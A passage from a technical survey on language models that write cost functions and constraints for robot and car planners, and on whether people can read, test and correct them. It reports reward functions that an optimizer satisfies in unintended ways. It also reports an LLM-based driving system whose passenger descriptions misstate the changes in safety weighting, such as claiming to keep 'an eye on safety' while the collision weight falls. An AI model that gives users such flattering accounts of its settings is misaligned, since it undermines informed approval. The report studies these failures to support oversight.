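The damage a grounding error can do depends on which changes the system permits. Four other systems also turn a model's output into navigation costs: Language as Cost, BehAV and E2Map, all from 2025, and NORM-Nav from 2026. Sun and colleagues compare them briefly:

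| System | What leads to a change | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Language as Cost | hazards the model sees in the current scene | risk costs on top of the obstacle map |
| BehAV | rules of behaviour in ordinary language | costs of places |
| E2Map | events the robot has experienced | costs of places |
| NORM-Nav | rules of behaviour in ordinary language | separate layers for objects, direction, speed and where the robot may go |
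| NavPatch | the current scene | obstacles added, removed or extended |

Language as Cost keeps every obstacle that the sensors have found, so a cupboard remains an obstacle even if the model wrongly classifies it as harmless. The model's mistakes can make the robot too cautious, or leave it no more careful than it would be without the model. NavPatch can also remove obstacles, as it must for the curtain, which makes a worse mistake possible. If the detector mistakes a glass door for the curtain, the robot may drive into the door. To limit this risk, Sun and colleagues prevent removals from erasing anything on the fixed map of the building, and let an added or extended obstacle override a removal where the two overlap.

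The other three depend on different kinds of information. A system that takes its costs from spoken or written rules can miss a hazard that no rule mentions. One that learns from events can respond to a fragile vase only after something has happened to it or to a similar object. The permission to remove obstacles deserves an overseer's closest attention because it is the only one of NavPatch's three corrections that can make the robot less careful than it would be using its sensors alone.

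### Omissions

Many specification errors are omissions. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) repeats a point from earlier work on AI safety, that leaving an outcome out of an objective amounts to declaring indifference to it. If a car's objective rewards progress and has no term for the passengers' comfort, the car can accelerate and brake hard without penalty. By contrast, someone who asks a guest to open a drawer doesn't need to add that the guest shouldn't break anything on the way.

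An objective can leave out a great deal without anybody noticing. When the optimizer of Yu and colleagues found movements that no real arm could perform, the one line they added to the reward code stood for five separate wishes:

- The hand should stay below a certain speed.
- The joints should stay below a certain speed.
- The object should move slowly.
- The object should move at the same speed as the gripper, so that the robot doesn't juggle it.
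- The gripper should be open when it is away from the object and closed when it is near.

None of these is in the instruction "push the box", so a reader who compared the first version of the objective with the instruction would have found nothing wrong. The researchers discovered the omissions from the robot's motion. Forgetting the line about the drawer handle at least left the drawer visibly shut, whereas here the robot achieved its task in a way nobody had thought to rule out.

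An omission from the objective may do no harm until the scene changes. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes how designers make sure a reward works in the scenes they think of, then send the robot into others, such as a new kind of terrain. The paper proposes that the robot treat the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the scenes the designer had in mind, and plan cautiously where that evidence is lacking. The optimizers in this report's systems instead take the objective literally in every scene.

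A language model that writes a new objective for each instruction has the advantage of being able to take the room as it is into account. But once written, the objective stays the same while the room changes, as it did when the box on the table lengthened the detour round the vase.

### Eight checks for an objective

Knox and colleagues devised eight checks and applied them to rewards from 19 publications on self-driving cars. The cars learned by trial and error in those studies, but Knox and colleagues note that the checks apply equally to the cost functions of planners. Failing one of the first four reveals a fault, and failing one of the last four is a warning. Applied to the drawer, they look like this:

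| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Does it reward a method instead of an outcome? | points for keeping the palm near the handle |
| Does it rank two motions in the opposite order to people? | an open drawer and a broken vase score above a closed drawer |
| Does it accept more risk than people would? | one broken vase in 20 attempts is an acceptable price |
| Does it contain a loophole? | the robot earns points each time it opens the drawer, so it keeps shutting it |
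| Does it leave out an outcome? | no term for the vase |
| Does it count an outcome twice? | one penalty for touching the vase and another for moving it |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | they changed the weights until one robot did well in one kitchen |
| Is the description incomplete? | the code doesn't show the weights |

The first check conflicts with planners' need for guidance. The term for the distance between palm and handle rewards a method, but it also guides the search. Knox and colleagues recommend that designers define the real objective and the guidance separately. A language model could do the same by labelling each term as either an outcome the person wants or guidance for the search. The overseer could then judge the outcome terms against the instruction and check that the guidance terms don't outweigh them.

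#### Comparing two whole motions

The second check is the most useful for an overseer, because it doesn't require reading the formula. Somebody picks two complete motions for which people would clearly agree which is better, and a program calculates which one the objective ranks higher. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions they could test this way ranked the crash higher.

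One of the seven comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator:

reward = d + 0.05v − 0.00002c − 2s − 2o

Here d is the progress along the route in metres, v the gain in speed in kilometres per hour, and c the damage from collisions on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two terms measure how far the car has strayed onto the pavement (s) and into the opposite lane (o). On a one-kilometre trip, a car that reaches 60 kilometres per hour, swerves into the opposite lane halfway and wrecks itself scores

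500 + 0.05 × 60 − 0.00002 × 1 − 2 × 1 = 501

The parked car scores 0, and a car that completes the trip scores 1,003. The comparison immediately shows that the penalty for a crash is smaller than the reward for a tiny amount of progress. Without it, a reader might well approve the formula, because every term is sensible and the collision term has the right sign.

Raising the penalty fixes the order of the two motions, but it may not make the objective safe. Suppose the penalty for a total wreck is 1,000 points. The crash then scores −499, well below the parked car. But a finished trip scores 1,003, which makes up for two crashes, so a car that crashed twice in two kilometres of driving would score no worse than a parked one. The third check catches this. For the objective to require 100,000 kilometres per crash, the penalty would have to be about 100 million. The two published functions that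 ranked the crash below parking also failed this check, and the stricter one allowed a collision about every kilometre.

Designers of learning systems have a reason to keep crash penalties small, because a car that is penalized heavily for every early crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a small penalty and raise it as the car improves. The reason mostly doesn't apply to the planners in this report, because they don't learn from crashes.

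The same comparison works for the vase. Suppose the objective deducts 10 points for every step the drawer is closed and 50 points, once, for knocking over the vase. The optimizer adds up deductions over the whole plan, so someone who compares only 50 with 10 may wrongly conclude that the vase matters five times as much as the drawer. Over 100 steps, an arm that stays still loses 1,000 points. An arm that knocks the vase over and has the drawer open after 20 steps loses 250, which is 200 for the drawer and 50 for the vase. The second plan scores much better, and the vase penalty would have to exceed 800 points for staying still to score higher.

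A home user can say which of two motions is worse without knowing what a weight is. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends this from single pairs of motions to a metric for how well a reward function's preferences agree with a person's. According to the paper, the metric misleads if the stated preferences aren't what the person really believes. It also covers only the motions somebody has chosen to compare. If the vase stays standing in every example, the metric can't show whether the reward function and the person agree about knocking it over.

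### How often experts get it wrong

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, to write a reward for a small problem. A simulated creature lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. Participants set four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They had an hour, during which they could train the creature and watch the results. In the end, 53% submitted a reward for which the best strategy was not the intended one in at least one layout of the grid.

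One participant gave −0.05 per step for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of these, and 1 for being neither. This looks reasonable and works when food and water are three steps apart. A typical good trip takes three steps to the food, about ten steps of eating before thirst returns, and three steps back. It earns 1.5 + 10 − 0.15, or 11.35 points, against 8 for spending those 16 steps beside the water. When the food is nine steps away, the same trip takes 28 steps and earns 14.05, against 14 for staying by the water. Most trips earn less, because the creature has only a 39% chance of reaching the food before it is thirsty, so its best strategy is to stay by the water permanently and remain hungry.

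Booth and colleagues trace many of the mistakes to participants' habit of rating how good each situation was, from best to worst. Of the participants, 83% did this, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Comparing 50 with 10 in the vase example is the same mistake. As in that example, a reward that failed in one layout could work in another. When food and water were close together, 83% of the rewards worked, but only 47% worked in every layout.

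Trial and error also tied the rewards to particular algorithms. Of 22 participants whose rewards could be assessed for this, 15 passed over a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate computer experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well the creature did, then changed how heavily the algorithm discounted the future. The new ranking had almost nothing in common with the old one. A planner's horizon has a similar effect, so old weights may no longer work after a team lengthens the horizon or replaces the optimizer.

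The study used one toy problem, and its standard was strict, since a reward had to work in every layout. But participants had just four numbers to set, with no robot or perception involved. They also wrote the objective themselves, while someone overseeing a robot has to judge an objective they didn't write.

### Objectives by recent models

Two studies from October 2026 tested rewards that newer language models wrote. Both trained policies on the rewards, so some of the failures may come from the training rather than the rewards.

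*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a model, here Claude Opus 5, writes a reward and revises it based on how the trained robot performs. On a set of tasks for simulated humanoids, 9 of 67 policies reached more than three quarters of the maximum benchmark score. Two of the researchers watched the results and judged all nine unnatural, with the humanoids flailing their way forward. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

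Part of the fault lies with the benchmark's own score, which people designed and which also rated a humanoid that hopped backwards about as highly. Most of the methods used that score to choose between rewards, so their choices ignored whatever it left out. Revising the rewards didn't reliably help either. Over five rounds on one set of manipulation tasks, the model's rewards moved measurably closer to the benchmark's own reward in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and further away in 10.

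Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, studied whether robots move in the way requested. A four-legged robot that should trot may earn a high reward for forward motion by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging the hind ones. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with six reward-design methods, including their own, and asked for particular gaits. For a canter, the robot's footfalls matched the gait in about 1% of cases with the two worst methods and about 70% with the three best. Because the model was the same throughout, the result depended largely on how each method used it. Their own method, which uses a second model to identify apparent faults in videos of the robot, was among the best.

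For planners, the gain from hand-written constraints in *ReKep* and the few valid but wrong motions from M3P-R1 give some idea of how common such errors are. Neither result is a general error rate. They differ in the model, the tasks and what counts as an error, and the *ReKep* result includes constraints that failed visibly.

### Testing the objective on many scenes

An objective that works in one layout can fail in another, so someone has to test it in many. For the first vase example, a program could lengthen the detour a centimetre at a time and record what the hand does. With the weight at 2, the hand would start to skim the vase once the detour passed 60 centimetres. The overseer could use that threshold, which isn't apparent from the weight alone.

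Choosing scenes that reveal a reward's flaws is hard. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that proposes driving scenes to the designer of a reward. The program helped more than choosing scenes at random or choosing ones that looked difficult. One of the most revealing scenes was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the reward led the car to crash. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive way to validate rewards for driving apart from Knox and colleagues' checks, which it calls impractical to apply by hand in such a complex setting. It suggests programs that generate critical scenes as a first step towards automating the checks.

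*PlannerForge* (Gao, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to run most of this process for motion planners in simulated traffic. A user can ask in ordinary language for a junction in Munich with a turning lorry. The system builds the scene from a real street map or finds a similar one in a database, and can then reroute vehicles, add or remove them, or make their drivers more aggressive. It runs the planner and records the path, any collision and the costs at each step. The user can also ask for a change to the objective, such as more weight on the distance to obstacles, and a language model edits the planner's settings file.

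In a test with a sample of 400, this tuning raised the planner's success rate from 50.4% to 70.2% and cut collisions from 19.0% to 8.4%. The edits are to ordinary weights in a readable file, so an engineer can see what changed. But tuning weights until the results improve is the trial and error that Knox and colleagues warn about. A team that works this way should reserve some scenes for the final test. It also has to decide what counts as success. If the test records only arrivals and collisions, the tuning may improve the results by making the ride less comfortable for passengers.

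PlannerForge's scenes are two-dimensional traffic layouts, so they test the planner and its cost function, but not whether a camera can detect the lorry. A robot that passes every such test can still fail to detect the vase. Testing detection requires putting real vases in front of the camera, including a glass one against the light and one half hidden behind a jug.

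## Whether people can read the objective

Engineers can test an objective in hundreds of scenes before release, but a home user has only a few seconds and the information on the screen to judge it. To approve the objective sensibly, the user needs to know more than what its symbols mean.

### Three levels of reading

Take the objective from the first vase example, with the weight on skimming the vase at 2. A person can understand it at three levels:

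1. Notation: the person knows that the 2 multiplies the penalty for skimming the vase, which object "vase" refers to, and that a low total is good.
2. Preference: given two motions, the person can tell which one the objective ranks higher. The detour costs 55 points and the path that skims the vase costs 60, so the detour is better.
3. Motion: the person can predict what the robot will do in this room without seeing the candidates first.

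The second level requires some arithmetic. The third requires some knowledge of the room and the planner, as well as a search through possible paths, which the optimizer does. In the kitchen simulations by Bae and colleagues, someone could have understood every line of the code without predicting that the robot would pass the child at full speed.

People can also reach the third level without the other two. Someone who sees the planned path on a screen knows where the hand will go, even if they don't understand the weights. But they can't tell what the hand will do if someone moves the vase, because that depends on the objective.

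### Explaining a reward and testing the explanation

Researchers were studying how to explain a robot's reward to people before language models began writing rewards. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, sort explanations into two groups. Some describe the features of the reward, which are the quantities it counts, and their weights. Others show behaviour. For the drawer, they might look like this:

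| Group | Kind of explanation | What the person would see |
|---|---|---|
| Features | full reward | every feature with its weight |
| Features | subset | only the features that matter most, such as path length and the vase |
| Features | abstraction | several features merged into one, such as "care around fragile things" |
| Behaviour | example motions | the best and the worst motion under the reward |
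| Behaviour | summary | what the arm does where a wrong move would cost most, such as right beside the vase |
| Behaviour | decomposition | the points from each feature: 40 + 20 for the direct path, 55 + 0 for the detour |

Sanneman and Shah also propose four measures of how well a person understands a reward. In free response, people describe in their own words how the robot decides. In feature sub-selection, they pick the relevant features from a list that includes irrelevant ones and give each a weight. In preference elicitation, they choose the best of several motions, and the score is the share of correct choices. In best demonstration, they produce the motion they think would score highest under the reward.

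For free response and feature sub-selection, the score is the overlap between the person's list and the robot's. Each list contains the features and every comparison between their weights. Suppose the reward counts the vase, path length and speed, in that order of weight. The robot's list then has six items, three features and three comparisons. Someone who mentions only the vase and path length, in the right order, matches three of the six and scores 0.5.

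These two measures mostly test what a person knows about the contents of the reward. Preference elicitation tests the second level of reading. It resembles the comparison of two whole motions that Knox and colleagues use to check an objective, except that here the objective supplies the right answer and the person is being tested. Best demonstration tests the third level, with this formula:

BD = 1 − [R(ξ*) − R(ξ_H)] / R(ξ*)

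R is the reward, ξ* is the best possible motion and ξ_H is the motion the person produced. The fraction is the difference in reward between the best motion and the person's, divided by the best motion's reward. The score works only if rewards are positive. In the vase example, the detour has a reward of −55 and the path that skims the vase has −60, so somebody who draws the worse path scores 1 + 5/55, or about 1.09, which is above the perfect score of 1.

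Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, avoid this by dividing by the gap between the best motion and the worst, ξ⁻:

BD = 1 − [R(ξ*) − R(ξ_H)] / [R(ξ*) − R(ξ⁻)]

If the worst motion has a reward of −155, the person who draws the path that skims the vase now scores 1 − 5/100, or 0.95. The owner of the vase would consider that prediction badly wrong, but it scores high because the two paths have similar rewards under the objective. Even a group with a high average may therefore fail to foresee the motions that matter to them. The formula also compares people's motions with the best one under the reward, so it can't show whether they would foresee a robot getting stuck in a local minimum.

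### What people learn from weights and heat maps

In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah found that showing people the reward directly was effective whether it had few features or many. Abstractions were the next most effective explanation. Sanneman and Shah had expected explanations of features to work better for simple rewards and demonstrations of behaviour to work better for complex ones. Their results don't support the second prediction when complexity means the number of features.

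Rewards with more features were harder to understand and increased people's mental workload. Workload was also higher when people received full or nearly full information about the reward, while abstractions reduced it when the reward was complex. For someone at home who has to approve an objective while cooking, a merged feature such as "care around fragile things" may be better than the full list of features, even though the list would teach them more.

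A person can know the weights and still not know what the robot will do. In the thesis *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) analysed how people's scores on the different measures varied together and found two components, one reflecting how closely a person's features and weights match the robot's and the other how closely the resulting behaviour matches. This supports treating the third level of reading as a separate skill.

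The 2023 study with Tucker is the most relevant to value maps, because its participants read heat maps of a reward. In one survey, with 51 participants, the map was a five-by-five grid of squares, each worth between −1 and +1. People ranked features of the reward by importance and then drew the path from start to goal that would collect the most reward. Finding the highest-value squares isn't enough to draw this path, because a longer path through lower-value squares can collect more reward. For example, seven squares worth 0.5 each add up to 3.5, while five squares worth 0.6 each add up to 3.0.

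Sanneman and colleagues deliberately varied the quality of the maps. They merged squares into one to eight regions, sometimes by reward and sometimes merely by row or column, and calculated how far each map misrepresented the true values. They called this error distortion. A second survey, with 47 participants, used colours instead of squares. The heat map gave the value of each colour, and people then planned a path through a separate grid of coloured samples. The table shows the rank correlation between distortion and people's scores, where −1 would mean that every increase in distortion came with a lower score:

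| Heat map | Ranking features | Drawing the best path |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, values change gradually | −0.97 | −0.63 |
| Squares, values random | −0.83 | −0.68 |
| Colours, values change gradually | −0.47 | not significant |
| Colours, values change in steps | −0.40 | not significant |

Better maps helped people rank features in all four cases, but clearly helped them draw paths only when the map and the task shared one grid. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that having to translate values from a separate map made planning harder. They also note that some participants in the colour survey found the best path by guessing, which would weaken any correlation.

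This is a reason to draw a robot's value map over the camera image of the table, as Huang and colleagues do in their figures, instead of in a panel beside it. People seem to have planned very well from accurate maps on the five-by-five grids, since the fitted line gives a path score of about 1 at zero distortion. But VoxPoser's maps are three-dimensional, with a million cells, and the cells at the front hide those behind them. Nobody knows how much of the participants' skill would carry over to these maps.

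### Formulas that people are too ready to approve

A system can also show people the conditions that the robot's plan has to satisfy. Quartey, Rosen and colleagues, in *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models*, describe a system called LIMP that does this for a mobile robot. GPT-4 translates the instruction into linear temporal logic, a notation for what must happen, in which order, and what must never happen. In the formula, an object can have a description such as

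yellow cabinet :: isabove(fridge :: isnextto(stove))

which means the yellow cabinet above the fridge that is next to the stove. Vision models find the objects, and a planner treats the areas to avoid as obstacles.

Before the robot moves, LIMP shows the user the descriptions of the objects and the order of the steps in English. If the user objects, GPT-4 writes a new formula. A fixed program produces the English description of the steps from the formula, so the description always matches what the planner receives, which a language model's paraphrase might not. Users can also see in a 3D view where the system has located each object, but they can't correct a wrong location there.

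The formula leaves out some information the user needs. It may require the robot never to go near the vase, but the distance that counts as "near" is set separately, either once by engineers or by the language model. Words such as "left" can also mislead, because LIMP works out "left of" and "in front of" from the origin of its map, which may not be where the user is standing. Someone on the other side of the table who reads "the vase left of the lamp" may approve the wrong vase.

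Quartey and colleagues tested the system on 150 instructions in five real environments. On the 39 instructions that combined spatial descriptions with conditions on order, it produced a successful plan for 79%, compared with 38% for each of two rival methods. Nobody checked the formulas in these tests. On another 37 instructions with complicated conditions on order, the sequence of steps matched the instruction for 76%. A user would have had to catch the other 24%, and Quartey and colleagues did not test whether users can.

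Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested something close to it, with discouraging results. They showed 62 people a game of capture the flag on a grid, along with conditions in signal temporal logic for the blue team's movements. The participants had to decide whether every plan that met the conditions would win the game and, if not, whether the conditions allowed a losing plan or no plan at all. They saw the conditions as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree.

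On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly. Half of the conditions were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. The format made no significant difference, so English text was not clearly better than the formula. People who knew formal logic did somewhat better but also tended to be overconfident. Participants were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

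People usually judged valid conditions correctly, but they also usually approved conditions that allowed the blue team to lose. For a robot, wrongly approving conditions is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting them. Suppose the conditions for the drawer require the hand to end at the handle and the drawer to end open. Many motions that satisfy them are fine, but one hits the vase. To see why the conditions should be rejected, a reader has to think of that motion without being shown it.

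LIMP's users check whether the objects and the order of steps are what they meant. This is easier because they know their own intention, whereas Siu and colleagues' participants had to reason about an unfamiliar game, so the participants' low scores don't directly apply to LIMP. The scores do undermine the common assumption that people can interpret temporal logic. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called it interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on people.

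### A passenger who approves a description

At the Delft University of Technology, Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026), in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, built a system in which the user approves a description and never sees the objective. A passenger says something like "I'm feeling dizzy". GPT-4o-mini then chooses a target speed and six whole numbers from 1 to 10, one for each adjustable term in the cost function of an MPPI planner. The planner doesn't use the numbers directly. A fixed formula converts them into weights:

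weight = nominal weight × number / mean of the six numbers

The nominal weights are values that the researchers tuned by hand for smooth and safe driving. For the dizzy passenger, the model chose 5, 7, 7, 6, 5 and 5, which have a mean of 5.83. For a passenger who had already said they were late and then asked the car to be quick because they were very late, it chose 9, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, with a mean of 4.33. The formula gives these weights:

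| What the term penalizes | Nominal weight | Dizzy: number | Dizzy: weight | Very late: number | Very late: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation from target speed | 2.2 | 5 | 1.89 | 9 | 4.57 |
| Acceleration and braking | 0.5 | 7 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.23 |
| Fast steering | 0.1 | 7 | 0.12 | 3 | 0.07 |
| Large steering angle | 2.0 | 6 | 2.06 | 3 | 1.38 |
| Distance from lane centre | 300 | 5 | 257 | 4 | 277 |
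| Risk of collision | 100 | 5 | 86 | 5 | 115 |

The number for collision risk is 5 in both cases, but its weight falls to 86 for the dizzy passenger and rises to 115 for the one in a hurry. The planner trades the terms against each other, so their ratios matter more than this weight, which on its own would make the hurried car look more careful. For the passenger in a hurry, the weight on collision risk is 25 times the weight on speed, down from 45 times in the nominal setting. For the dizzy passenger, that ratio stays at 45, but the ratio of collision risk to acceleration and braking falls from 200 to 143, so the car will accept more risk than before to avoid braking hard.

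An engineer can work this out with a calculator, but the passenger can't, because the prompt forbids the model to mention weights, parameters or costs in its description. The dizzy passenger reads that the car will drive more smoothly, with gentler turns and no sudden acceleration or braking, but not that smoothness now counts for more relative to collision risk. In another exchange, a passenger asks the car to be "super fast". The description includes the phrase "keeping an eye on safety", although the weight on collision risk fell by 29% relative to the weight on speed.

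#### The promised ride and the measured one

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues measured how the car drove in a simulated merge into busy traffic. These are averages over the manoeuvre:

| Request | Steering rate (rad/s) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm feeling dizzy." | 0.67 | 0.25 | 3.33 |
| Feeling better, "drive normally" | 0.62 | 0.22 | 3.50 |
| "Be conservative." | 0.71 | 0.28 | 3.14 |
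| "I am running late." | 0.70 | 0.24 | 3.53 |
| "We are very late, please be quick." | 0.85 | 0.28 | 3.52 |

The car drove a little more slowly for the dizzy passenger than in normal driving, with a slightly smaller average steering angle, but it turned the wheel 8% faster and accelerated or braked 14% harder. When asked to be conservative, it accelerated and braked as hard as it did for the passenger who was very late. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues write that requests for comfort led to lower acceleration and steering rates, which is true compared with the most urgent request but not compared with normal driving.

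The paper gives one figure per request without a spread, so chance could explain differences this small. The car also had to fit in with other vehicles, which limited how smoothly it could merge. Neither explanation helps the passenger, who approved a smoother ride. The description was a poor prediction of the motion, although it was a fair account of the weights, since the penalties on acceleration and fast steering did go up.

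#### A collision at the nominal weight

The system can also adjust the weights to suit a written description of the traffic. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues tried this on a motorway ramp, where the car had to yield to a vehicle that would not make room and then merge behind it. One description was of a car that had already joined the lane, with a clear path ahead and no immediate risk of collision. The researchers applied the resulting weights from the start, before any of this was true, and the car collided with the other vehicle.

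The model had chosen 7, 3, 5, 5, 5 and 5 for that description. The mean is 5, so the weight on collision risk was 100, its nominal value. An engineer who checked that weight for safety would have found nothing wrong. But the weight on speed was 40% above nominal, and the weight on acceleration and braking was 40% below. The car drove safely with a cautious description for the ramp and the original one only after the merge.

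The cost function also puts a very high penalty on any path whose estimated probability of collision exceeds 5%, and the language model can't alter this safeguard. It didn't prevent the crash, and the paper doesn't explain why. A known weakness of such penalties is that if every path the planner samples is over the limit, they all receive the penalty, and it no longer helps the planner choose between them.

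Martinez-Baselga and colleagues acknowledge that explanations from language models can be unfaithful, and they rely on passengers to correct the car with further requests. They tested the system only in simulation, with prepared requests, and report no participants. The approval step is the system's main protection against misunderstandings, but nobody has measured how well passengers would perform it.

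### What each view is good for

The evidence so far comes from different tasks, so it doesn't allow a ranking of maps, code, weights and paraphrases. It does suggest where each is likely to help or mislead:

| What the overseer sees | Notation | Preference | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional value map | easy with a key to the colours, and wrong positions may stand out | partly, since a path's score depends on many cells | plausible for short routes if the map lies over the scene |
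| Code | requires programming | only with the weights and the planner's other terms | hard, because the reader has to imagine the room |
| Weights | easy if the terms have clear names | requires the typical size of each term as well | hard |
| Paraphrase | easy | vague, because it leaves out amounts | can point in the wrong direction |

The paraphrase is the easiest to read and the most likely to give a false sense of understanding. It could improve if a fixed program, rather than the language model, produced it by calculating from the planner. In the first vase example, the program could show the user that the hand will go round the vase, and that it will skim the vase if the way round becomes more than 20 centimetres longer than the direct path. These two facts cover the second and third levels of reading, and the user doesn't need to know what a weight is to understand them.

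In the car, the program could run the planner with the old and new weights in the same simulated traffic and report the difference. The dizzy passenger would then have read that the new setting makes the car steer slightly faster than in normal driving, and might have declined it.

### A test that nobody seems to have run

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study in which people read a value map, reward terms or constraints written by a language model and then predicted the robot's motion. The closest study is *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026). In its system, a language model turns people's wishes into written rules, such as keeping further from people in a certain kind of room. It then turns the rules into four weights between 0 and 1, for efficiency, distance from objects, distance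 from people, and speed. A trained network, rather than a planner, drives the robot according to the weights.

Twenty-four participants looked at pictures of rooms, stated their preferences and rated what two language models produced from them. On a seven-point scale, the rules averaged 6.35 for one model and 6.08 for the other, and the explanations of the rules averaged 5.88 and 5.29. Ratings of the explanations that came with the weights were also broadly favourable. But the robot didn't act on any of these weights during the study, and nobody asked the participants to predict what it would do. High ratings are weak evidence of understanding, because Siu and colleagues found that people can be equally confident whether they are right or wrong.

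Separate trials on a real robot show how a clear label can lead to a wrong prediction. In a home kitchen, a preference for efficiency shortened the robot's average route from 3.26 to 2.96 metres, but its average speed fell from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second, so the trip took roughly 33 seconds instead of 14. Efficiency means a short route in this system, but someone who read "efficiency: high" would probably have expected the robot to arrive sooner. Sethuraman and colleagues don't explain the drop in speed, which could come from the other weights or from the trained network.

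Two other studies involve people and robot rewards but don't test whether people can read the reward. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants saw a robot arm's current path beside the path they were supposed to obtain, then corrected the arm in words without needing to look at the reward. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) compares three ways for an arm to ask people for demonstrations. In one, the arm explains which feature of its reward is poorly specified, and in another it first carries out a motion based on the reward it has learned. The study measures how much people's demonstrations then improve the reward, not whether people could have predicted the arm's next movement.

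The missing experiment would not be hard to set up. Researchers could show people the drawer and the vase with a map, the code, the weights or a paraphrase, and ask them to draw the path they expect the robot's hand to take. They could then run the planner and compare its path with the drawings, including which side of the vase each one passes. Some of the objectives should leave out the vase, because participants in Siu and colleagues' study most readily made the mistake of approving conditions that permit a bad outcome.

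## Whether people can correct the objective

Suppose someone looks at the map before the arm moves and sees that the vase is missing. They now have to get the vase onto the map, or keep the arm away from it some other way. A good correction passes four tests:

1. Effect: the motion changes in the way the person wanted.
2. Side effects: the rest of the robot's behaviour stays as it was.
3. Duration: the change lasts as long as the person wants and no longer.
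4. Timing: the change arrives before the hand reaches the vase.

Even an edit that changes the objective exactly as intended can fail to change the robot's motion. In the first vase example, raising the weight from 1 to 1.4 brings the cost of the direct route to 54, still below the detour's 55, so the hand still skims the vase. The route doesn't change until the weight passes 1.5. A person who loses patience and sets it to 10 gets the detour, but the hand will now go up to a metre out of its way to avoid the vase.

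### Where a person can intervene

| Intervention | With the vase | What its success depends on |
|---|---|---|
| New sentence | "keep further from the vase" | how the language model rewrites the objective |
| Changed weight | raise it from 1 to 2 | the other weights and the length of the detour |
| Edited map | draw a zone around the vase | whether the drawing survives when the system redraws the map |
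| Added constraint | never come within ten centimetres | whether a permissible route exists |
| Stop | press a button | whether the signal goes straight to the controller |

Correcting the robot with a sentence takes the least effort from the person and relies most on the language model. A sentence can also produce other interventions in the table. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024), people tell a moving robot to stay out of an area behind caution tape or away from spilled coffee. A vision-language model identifies the area they mean, and the system adds it to a safety controller's constraints. A new prohibition can leave the robot with nowhere to go, as happened when RECAST's robot had to keep off the bumpy grass.

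### Sentences that become costs

The costmap network that competed with VoxPoser in 2023 was a variant of one designed for corrections. Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, trained the original to turn a written sentence into an extra cost for a planner. The network receives the sentence, a picture of the table from above and the position of the gripper. It produces a map of costs and a mask that selects which cells of the map count. The planner then minimises

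new cost = task cost + base cost + (correction map × mask)

where the base cost covers collisions and the limits of the joints.

The system uses a mask to distinguish lasting corrections from temporary ones. For "go slower" or "stay away from the bottle", the mask covers the whole map, and the system adds the new cost to everything the robot does afterwards. For "go to the left of the bottle", the mask leaves only a path to that spot, and the system suspends the original task until the gripper gets there.

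The training data came from 100 simulated scenes, each with two of four objects (a cracker box, a bleach bottle, a can of Spam and a mustard bottle), and the sentences came from templates. Without corrections, the planner failed to reach its goal in 6.4% of cases. One correction rescued 81% of these failures and a second raised that to 93%, so overall success rose from 94% to 98% and then 99%. In these cases the planner had the right goal but got stuck in a local minimum. A person who can see the whole table can often find a route that the planner missed.

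The sentences were less reliable when they alone had to specify the goal. Given only a sentence, the planner succeeded in 69% of the cases it could solve with coordinates. Requests to go faster or slower always worked, and "stay away" worked in 95% of cases. "Left of" and "right of" an object worked in 45% and 49% of cases, and on long paths in only 12% and 17%. On a real robot arm, the network succeeded with new wording in 17 of 20 trials but with unfamiliar objects in only 4 of 10. If the scene contained two objects of the same kind, the network drew a path to each.

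In the training data, the cost in a "stay away" map is the negative of the distance from the object's centre, so it keeps falling all the way to the edge of the table. As a side effect, a request to stay away from one bottle changes the cost of every cell, and a gripper already well clear of the bottle still lowers its cost by moving further away. VoxPoser's avoidance maps mostly limit the change to the area around the object.

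When a correction fails, the person needs to know why before trying another. *ExTraCT* (2024) criticises systems that learn a direct mapping from sentences to motions, including Sharma and colleagues' network, because a failure could come from misunderstanding the sentence, misreading the scene or changing the path badly. *ExTraCT* instead matches the sentence to a feature described in words. The criticism applies only partly to Sharma and colleagues' network, which produces a costmap that an engineer can inspect.

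### Corrections in conversation

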